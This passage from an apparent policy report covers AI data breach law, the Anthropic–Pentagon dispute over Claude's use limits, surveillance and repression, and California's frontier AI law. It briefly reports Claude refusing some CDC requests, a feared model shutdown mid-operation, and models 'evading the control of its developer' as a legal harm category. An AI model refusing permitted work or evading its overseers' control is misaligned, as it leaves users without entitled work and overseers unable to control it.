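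Italy's data protection authority argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before February 2024, and it sent those that were continuing, such as ChatGPT's false statements about people, to Ireland. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. The opinion describes the issue as arising "mainly" with continuing violations, and the judge took that to mean that it could arise with finished ones too. The judge also thought that the question of which authority could examine a violation should be settled before any authority examined the nature of the violation.

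The Tribunale di Roma did not consider any of OpenAI's nine other objections, including one about the breach notice, so its judgment did not settle whether OpenAI broke the law. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), no other European authority had reached a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

Lawyers disagree about what should happen next. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) presumes that the Irish authority will take over the case. *Establish, Then Escape?*, on the European Law Blog, argues that Ireland may have no power to do so, because that power comes from OpenAI's Irish office, which did not exist when the conduct took place. If an office opened later were enough, a company could launch a product across Europe, wait for the investigations, and move them to one country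 by opening an office there just before the first fine. The article's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer with no EU office, which about a dozen authorities were investigating separately.

This looks like a real gap, although it rests on one judgment by a single judge, who made each side pay its own costs because the questions were new. National authorities can still take urgent temporary measures, so a ban like the one in March 2023 would probably still be possible. The 2023 ban arguably changed OpenAI's behavior more than the fine did.

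### What a company must do after a breach

The GDPR's rules on breaches work in stages, and the ChatGPT fault is a good illustration of most of them.

The company first has to decide whether a breach has happened. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide, defines one as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorized disclosure of personal data, or unauthorized access to it. The definition does not require an attacker, so deleting the only copy of a patient's records by mistake would count. Showing one ChatGPT user's address to another also counted.

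The company then has to assess the risk. Under Article 33, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, it must notify the authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must do so promptly, and if possible no more than 72 hours after it learns of the breach. If the notice is late, the company must give reasons.

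OpenAI met the deadline but notified the wrong authority. It told the Irish authority on March 23, the day before it formally set up its Irish subsidiary, and assumed that the Irish would pass the information on. The Garante replied that a company without an EU office must notify the authority of every country where the breach affects people. The rule was perhaps less clear than this reply suggests. The EDPB revised the paragraph on this situation in its *Guidelines 9/2022* (2022) because it saw a need to clarify it, and the final version dates from March 28, 2023, eight days after the fault.

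If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. OpenAI rated the risk as low but emailed them anyway. In its initial charges, the Garante treated those emails as an admission that the risk was high. That was unfortunate, because it gives other companies a reason not to send voluntary warnings. The Garante was fairer in its final decision, where it counted in OpenAI's favor that few people were affected, the data was ordinary and the repair was quick.

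The European Commission has proposed easing these duties by extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Governments were still negotiating the text in May 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows. Under the proposal, a company in OpenAI's position would no longer have to notify anyone if OpenAI's assessment of the risk was right.

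### Compensation in Europe

A fine goes to the state, so people who want compensation have to claim it under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers both financial damage and "non-material" damage, such as distress. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a violation alone does not entitle someone to compensation. The claimant must prove some damage, but it does not have to be serious.

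Later that year the court considered a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that exposed the data of millions of people. It held that fear of future misuse can count as damage, and that the agency had to prove its security had been adequate. But in a 2024 case, the court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse did not justify compensation. A German electronics store had handed one customer's paperwork to another by mistake and got it back within about half an hour, apparently before anyone had read it.

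Compensation is usually small. In November 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested about €100 for a person whose only harm was losing control of data that outsiders had collected from Facebook. At that rate, the 440 Italians whose data was exposed would have received about €44,000 in total, giving a lawyer little reason to take the case.

### The American approach

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 33. In 2002, California passed the first state law requiring companies to notify people of breaches, and by 2018 every state had one. These laws differ on deadlines, whether the company must also tell a state official, and which data they cover. Most apply to a name combined with something a thief could readily use, such as a Social Security number or a full card number with its security code. The last four digits of a card are not usually enough, so the ChatGPT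 fault probably triggered few of these laws.

Notice also does not guarantee that anyone can sue. A claimant in federal court needs standing, and the leading case on standing for misused personal information is the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*.

Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California in 2011. The dealer ran a credit check with TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, and the report included a warning that Ramirez's name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The dealer refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it instead.

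Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained the same kind of alert. Congress had required credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate and given consumers a right to damages for willful violations. A jury awarded the group more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million.

The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that most of the group could not sue in federal court. During the seven months the case covered, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of the people to third parties such as lenders. Those people had standing because their injury resembled defamation, which courts have recognized for centuries. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but the two sides agreed that TransUnion had not sent it to anyone in that period. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared them to the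 subject of an insulting letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer.

The 6,332 people also argued that TransUnion might have sent out their reports at any time. The court answered that a risk of future harm can justify an order to stop the conduct, but does not by itself justify damages. The result might differ if the risk caused a separate injury, such as distress, but the group had not shown that most of its members knew about the alerts.

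### Do courts undercount privacy harm?

The law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove have argued for years that data breaches harm people even when the harm is hard to prove in court. In *Risk and Anxiety* (2018) they pointed out that criminals may wait a long time before using stolen data, so victims who sue promptly can seldom show a loss. If victims wait until they have lost something, they can seldom show which breach caused it. In *Privacy Harms* (2022) they added that many privacy violations do a little harm to a great many people, so each person's share may look too trivial for a court even though the total is large. They also argued that courts should not always insist on proof of harm, because many privacy lawsuits are meant to deter companies from breaking the law.

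The *TransUnion* figures support their argument about deterrence. The company was equally careless with all 8,185 files, but it could be held liable in federal court only to the 23% of people whose inaccurate reports went out. Whether a person's report went out depended largely on whether they happened to apply for credit in those seven months. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, asked how likely disclosure had to be if a chance of nearly one in four was not enough.

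The majority based the limit mainly on who should enforce the law, rather than on privacy. The Constitution allows federal courts to decide actual disputes and leaves general law enforcement to the executive branch, which answers to voters and has to choose its priorities. If Congress could let anyone sue over any violation, private lawyers would be making those choices. This is a serious argument, but it does not establish that the 6,332 people were unharmed. It also assumes that a public agency will act where private claimants cannot.

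Some victims of breaches can still sue under the rule. In 2022 a federal appeals court let a former employee of ExecuPharm, a pharmaceutical services company, sue the company after hackers posted the employee's data on the dark web. The Supreme Court's limit also does not apply in state courts. California lets victims of certain breaches claim roughly $100 to $800 each without proving a loss, if the company's security was unreasonably poor.

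### Why regulators pay so much attention to breaches

A data breach is much easier to assess than whether a company's interests justify training a model on much of the public web. A breach has a date and usually a countable number of victims. OpenAI could search its logs and list the people affected, and an official could check its notice against a 72-hour deadline. On training, the Garante took more than a year and a half to rule on the narrower issue of whether OpenAI had documented its reasons.

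Breaches are also frequent, so authorities have staff and forms ready for them. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 breach notifications a day across Europe in the year to January 2025. These figures exist because organisations have a duty to report breaches, and they help to justify the attention breaches receive.

Reported data breaches have recently risen sharply in some places, and AI seems to be part of the reason. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is an increase from fewer than seven a day to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but a report seldom proves what tools an intruder used, and one break-in at a shared supplier can produce many reports.

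Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not a new kind of attack. It thought ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them. People still direct most attacks, although in July 2026 AI agents carried out the breach involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

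### Harm without a breach

None of these procedures starts when a company works out something sensitive from data it already holds, as Target did when it inferred which customers were pregnant. AI makes such inferences cheap. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to guess personal details such as each writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at around a hundredth of the cost of paying people to do it. When one writer complained about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual traffic maneuver, the model inferred that they lived in Melbourne. Models have improved a great deal since then.

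Other parts of the GDPR do cover some of this. *Österreichische Post*, the case that set the rule on compensation, was about an inference. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings for election advertising, and the claimant was upset to find himself linked to a party he did not support. The postal service had not leaked the estimate or passed it to anyone. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the Court of Justice held that data that indirectly reveals something sensitive, such as a spouse's name that discloses a person's sexual orientation, deserves the same protection as openly sensitive data.

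But a company that infers something about a person does not have to report it to the regulator within 72 hours or warn the person, as it would after a high-risk breach. People may have to find out for themselves, by asking the company what it holds on them or by noticing an odd advertisement.

American claimants also have to show standing. A federal court might well find none if the inference stayed inside the company, even if Congress had prohibited making it, because such an inference closely resembles Kavanaugh's example of a letter left in a desk drawer. California treats inferences as personal information that residents can ask to see, which helps somewhat if they already suspect that a company has made inferences about them.

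## Authoritarian use: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and kills people without human control. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, responded by labeling the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the label was legal.

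Neither case established that the Pentagon had used Claude to spy on Americans. The parties disputed who may rule out such a use in advance. Anthropic tried to do so by contract, which shows how few other ways there are to limit a government's use of AI.

### The two limits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out most of the facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a version called Claude Gov, with looser terms than those for ordinary customers. The Pentagon could use it to analyze foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but never for the two forbidden purposes.

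Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. For some time the Pentagon did not seem to object to the limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That fall the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address".

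On February 24 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some agencies up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. The formal designation on March 3 was narrower and shut Anthropic out of the Pentagon's own sensitive systems. It was the first designation of this kind for an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic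 Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

### The Pentagon's case

The best argument for the Pentagon is that elected officials should set defense policy. Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, and voters can remove its members. A company that adds its own prohibitions is making policy without having been elected. Many people may like Anthropic's two limits, but another supplier could just as easily set limits they dislike, such as forbidding the military to use its software in defense of Taiwan.

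Anthropic's restrictions also raise practical worries, because "mass surveillance" has no agreed definition and an officer in the middle of an operation can't stop to negotiate one. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions if the department called to ask for them in real time. The government's lawyers also pointed to an episode in 2025 when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency.

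There was little evidence for the practical worries. The health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the government later accepted that the company did not have the access to do so. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque.

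The remaining issue was whether the government could trust Anthropic. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This worry has some basis, because although Anthropic cannot patch a model in use, it trains each replacement, so its intentions matter whenever the Pentagon upgrades. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new model before approving it.

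### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's simplest argument was that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy something else. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued this at the same hearing and added that Hegseth had a legal duty to look for less intrusive measures first. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and Hegseth had said there were many others.

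It also argued that "lawful" is a weak limit when the customer has so much influence over what the word means. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, for example, calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban such weapons. The department can also rewrite its directives. Laws on surveillance are harder to change, but they leave large gaps.

Even so, a supplier cannot be relied on to protect civil liberties. Anthropic could not tell whether the Pentagon was keeping to the terms, and a company's policies or owners can change.

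### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had issued designations under two statutes. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), it challenged one designation before Lin in San Francisco and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Lin, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked the first designation |
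| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the second designation during the case |
| August 27 | Lin, San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the second designation, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a hearing first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of adversaries.

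Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but not that it could impose the wider penalties. She rejected one claim about the separation of powers, along with claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

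The D.C. Circuit had signaled caution in April, when its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that he took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

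Part of the disagreement comes from the statutes. The statute before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or manipulate a product. But Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

The courts also reviewed different measures. Lin considered a designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the order and the ban are the hardest to explain as a response to contract terms. Government lawyers retreated from the ban in court, saying contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

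The two rulings do conflict on free speech, though. The D.C. Circuit held that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms (Reason, *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Michael's memo supports both readings, because in it he complained about the terms and also about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but it explains less well why the Pentagon would tell unrelated businesses to stop buying it too.

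On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's August ruling. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin has blocked the president's government-wide ban.

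The ruling also matters to other suppliers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group, warns that it widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. If a company can lose far more than one contract by insisting on a limit, fewer companies will insist, and officials will have used a power meant for security against a company that disagreed with them.

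### When the state is the customer and the regulator

After the crash in Florida, a jury could make Tesla pay damages and a federal agency could investigate its software. Neither check works well against a government that misuses AI, because the government may be the wrongdoer while also being the customer that sets the terms and the regulator that would enforce the rules.

The US government is immune from lawsuits for damages over torts except where Congress has allowed them, and Congress has excluded claims over officials' policy judgments and combat in wartime. Secrecy also makes it harder to sue, because people who don't know that an agency is watching them can't easily prove an injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had no standing to challenge a surveillance law, because they could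 not show that the government had intercepted their calls or was certain to do so.

Regulators are not much help either, since most of them answer to the same executive as the army and the police. Lawmakers often exempt security agencies entirely. The EU's AI Act, for instance, bans some intrusive practices but exempts national security.

That leaves constitutional rights, contract terms, new legislation and export controls. The Anthropic dispute shows the weakness of contract terms. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI said the deal had safeguards, but Amodei dismissed them as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. Whoever was right, one supplier's refusal achieves little if another will accept the work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described this kind of structural problem, and a law binding every supplier and agency would deal with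 it better than contract terms.

### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

Surveillance law has a gap that helps explain Anthropic's concern. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search a home. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for information they hand to a third party, such as a bank or a phone company.

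The court limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records, nearly 13,000 points, without a warrant. The court ruled five to four that this was a search and had required a warrant.

An agency can also buy similar records. A weather app, for example, might collect its users' locations and sell them to a data broker, which sells them to the agency. Government lawyers have argued that *Carpenter* is about forcing a company to hand over records, and that an agency may buy what any other customer could. A federal statute bars phone companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it generally does not cover brokers.

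The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, took this position in a January 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden, which said its staff had searched Americans' location data five times in two and a half years. The agency's reading of the law would have allowed many more searches, so its own restraint kept the number well short of mass surveillance.

For a long time, the work of analyzing data limited surveillance. A file with billions of location points is useless until somebody goes through it, and analysts are expensive. AI can do much of that work cheaply, combining a person's movements with their purchases and posts. So a practice that was lawful and fairly harmless at a small scale may become mass surveillance without any change in the law, and a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would permit it.

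Congress could close the gap. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not pass it. The bill would have stopped agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get.

### Tokson's anti-authoritarian Fourth Amendment

Matthew Tokson, who wrote *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* with Arbel and Lin, thinks the courts could do more. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2025), he argues that AI removes practical limits on repression. Rulers have always needed people to watch, arrest and if necessary shoot their opponents, and those people can refuse. AI systems can now do much of the watching, and automated police or soldiers might one day do the arresting and shooting.

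In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and perhaps 180,000 informers, together about one for every 60 residents. That October some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. A government with automated forces would not have to worry about disobedience.

Tokson reads the Fourth Amendment as a defense against this kind of power, and its history partly supports him. In the 1760s British officials used general warrants, which named no suspect, to arrest people connected with a newspaper that had attacked the king's government. The American founders knew these cases well and wrote the amendment partly to prevent such warrants.

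In an earlier article, *The Emerging Principles of Fourth Amendment Privacy* (2020), Tokson drew three factors from the Supreme Court's decisions. A court should be readier to find a search when the government looks into something intimate, when it collects a lot of information, and when the surveillance is cheap. Cost matters because police will save an expensive method for serious cases, which limits its use. Under the anti-authoritarian reading, judges would also consider the danger that a method could help the executive suppress opposition.

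Suppose a city runs its street cameras through facial recognition for a year and lists everyone who attended a protest. Under the older cases, this might not be a search, since anyone can see a person on a public street. Under Tokson's approach, it probably would be, because the list is long, costs almost nothing per person to compile, and reveals people's politics.

This approach is difficult because the same cameras can find a missing child, and judges would have to guess how a future government might use them. People whom the police watch but never charge may also get no hearing, because many cases under the amendment begin when a defendant asks a court to exclude evidence. No reading of the Constitution will restrain a leader who ignores the courts. The approach is likely to be most useful early, while judges still have the authority to stop a system before officials come to depend on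 it.

### Xinjiang

China's treatment of the Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang is the best-documented case of repression with these tools. Police there used a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flagged people for investigation. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's mobile app and found that the system treated lawful behavior as suspicious, including using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and having certain apps on one's phone.

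According to the China Cables, leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to what the government called education and training, and detained another 706 as criminals. China says the centers taught job skills and countered extremism. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

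Xinjiang only partly supports Tokson's argument, because the system needed an enormous number of people. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 90,000 police and security jobs advertised over roughly a year starting in 2016. The government also sent more than a million officials to visit or stay with families. The software helped officials decide whom to detain, but people collected much of the data and carried out the detentions. AI has become far more capable since then, so a similar campaign today might need fewer people.

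### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

It is impossible to tell from Xinjiang how much difference the technology made, because the government did so many other things there at once. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues tried to measure the technology's effect across China. They combined almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with about 9,000 episodes of unrest from a database of news reports.

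They first compared each area with itself over time and found that local police bought more facial recognition after a period of unrest. It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because it might have died down anyway and the places that bought most may differ from the others. To test this, they used the weather, which local governments can't control, since people are more likely to protest on a fine day. Good weather led to less unrest in areas that had already bought more facial recognition than in areas that had bought less.

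The companies also gained, producing about 49% more software in the two years after winning a government contract than before it, including products for ordinary customers. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other. Authoritarian governments therefore may not fall behind in AI.

This is good evidence, though not conclusive. Camera purchases, unlike the weather, are not close to random, and a police force that buys cameras may also be hiring officers or becoming harsher. News reports also miss many protests in a country that censors the news, and they might miss more in the most tightly controlled areas.

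The technology also spreads through trade. In related work, the same group counted 201 deals in which Chinese companies exported facial recognition, compared with 128 for American companies. Export controls are one of the few legal tools that reach foreign governments. In October 2019 the United States restricted sales of American technology to 28 Chinese organizations because of Xinjiang, including 20 police and government bodies and the camera maker Hikvision. These controls can raise costs, but they came after most of the system was in place and do nothing about surveillance at home.

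### False alarms and blind spots

AI may not be able to pick out opponents before they act, partly because even an accurate system can flag far more innocent people than plotters. Suppose a region has 20 million adults, 2,000 of whom are planning violence, and a system is right about 99% of the people in each group. It will flag 1,980 plotters and 199,980 innocent people, so only about 1 in 100 of those flagged is planning violence. Actual systems are unlikely to be nearly that accurate, since plotters are rare and do not all behave alike.

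Whether this protects anyone depends on the government. A police force that needs evidence for each arrest would find the list almost useless. The false alarms matter much less to a government prepared to detain everyone on the list, and may even help it by frightening everyone else. In Xinjiang, errors seem to have widened the repression without making it fail.

Blind spots are a more serious problem for the rulers. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Journal of Democracy, 2023), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts argue that repression damages the data AI learns from. People who fear punishment hide what they think, and censors delete much of what they do say. A model trained on the remainder will have few examples of real dissent, so harsher repression may leave a government less able to see it.

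Events in late 2022 fit this argument. On November 24 a fire killed at least ten people in an apartment building in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, and many Chinese people blamed the country's strict Covid controls for trapping the victims. Protests broke out in Urumqi, one of the most closely watched cities in the world, and spread to Shanghai, Beijing and elsewhere within days. Surveillance had not prevented the protests, but the police afterward used phone location data and facial recognition to trace participants, including some who had covered their faces.

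## Existential threat: California's frontier AI law and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to keep the most powerful AI models from causing a catastrophe. Exactly a year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first law of its kind in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

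Both bills apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some supporters of the bills fear that such a model could wipe out humanity, though experts disagree widely about how likely that is. SB 53 covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, but it does not use the word "extinction".

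### The bill Newsom vetoed and the law he signed

Both texts use computing power to decide which models count. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and in SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, the threshold is 10^26 operations (basic calculations) during training. SB 1047 also had rules for large computing clusters, the smallest of which could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Running flat out, such a cluster would reach the threshold in

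10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds

or about 11.6 days. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training begins.

SB 1047 would have applied only if that computing power cost more than $100 million. SB 53 has no cost test, but it reserves most of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A startup that spent $200 million on training before it had sold anything would have had to meet all of SB 1047's requirements. Under SB 53, it has to publish basic information about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law's fines apply only to the larger companies.

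| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training a model with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Those training a model with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |
| Harm | Mass casualties or, for some kinds of event, at least $500 million in damage; also other harms of similar gravity | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
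| Main duties | Take reasonable care, be able to shut the model down, hire a yearly auditor, hold back unreasonably risky models | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees whose job involves critical safety risks |
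| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a developer had been careful enough. SB 53 instead requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. Each framework must cover ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities and protects its models from theft, but the law sets no minimum standard for most of them. A company that promised very little could therefore comply fairly easily.

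SB 1047 would also have allowed much larger fines than SB 53 does. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum was $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one, but only if the violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to face it and a much smaller share for Google or Meta.

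SB 53 is stronger on information. Large developers have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This matters because a company may use a model for months before the public hears of it. Developers also have to give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But an engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

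### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that SB 1047 ignored where people used a model and would have applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. He agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

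Supporters of the bill were unconvinced. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement published by California Senate District 11.

Newsom's main reason for vetoing SB 1047 does not explain why he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold even though, according to its own findings, smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks. He probably signed SB 53 because wrongly including a harmless model would do less harm. The developer would have to publish some unnecessary documents, whereas a similar mistake under SB 1047 could have delayed a product or led to a lawsuit.

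SB 53 also fits Newsom's demand that rules rest on evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on the law's first year, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 tries to get the evidence first by relying on companies to manage the risk and disclose what they find, while giving officials some means of checking. Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs better evaluators, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a way to address AI that fully automates AI research.

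Other states have mostly followed the milder model. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), several state bills after the veto put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on the condition that a later amendment make it nearly identical to California's law, as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*.

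### How a fear of extinction became a threshold of 50 deaths

SB 53 counts a catastrophe only if it involves a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

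There are good reasons to write the law this way. A court can count deaths and add up damage, but it would struggle to decide whether a company had raised the chance of human extinction from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000. A low threshold should also cover many of the larger dangers, since a weapon that could kill everyone could also kill 50 people. And a legislator who finds extinction far-fetched can still vote for the bill out of concern about cyberattacks or homemade pathogens.

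The 50-person threshold in SB 53 has no scientific basis. An earlier draft set it at 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis, and would have required independent audits from 2030. The final law lowered the threshold and dropped the audit requirement. The July 2026 text of a federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

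These substitutes for extinction leave gaps. The law puts a danger to 51 people in the same category as a danger to eight billion, with the same maximum fine, so it gives companies no extra reason to worry about the worst outcomes. It also requires the harm to come from a single incident. If a model helped 100 unconnected criminals kill ten people each, 1,000 people would die, but no single incident would pass 50 deaths. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 federal draft, left out the single-incident condition, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out.

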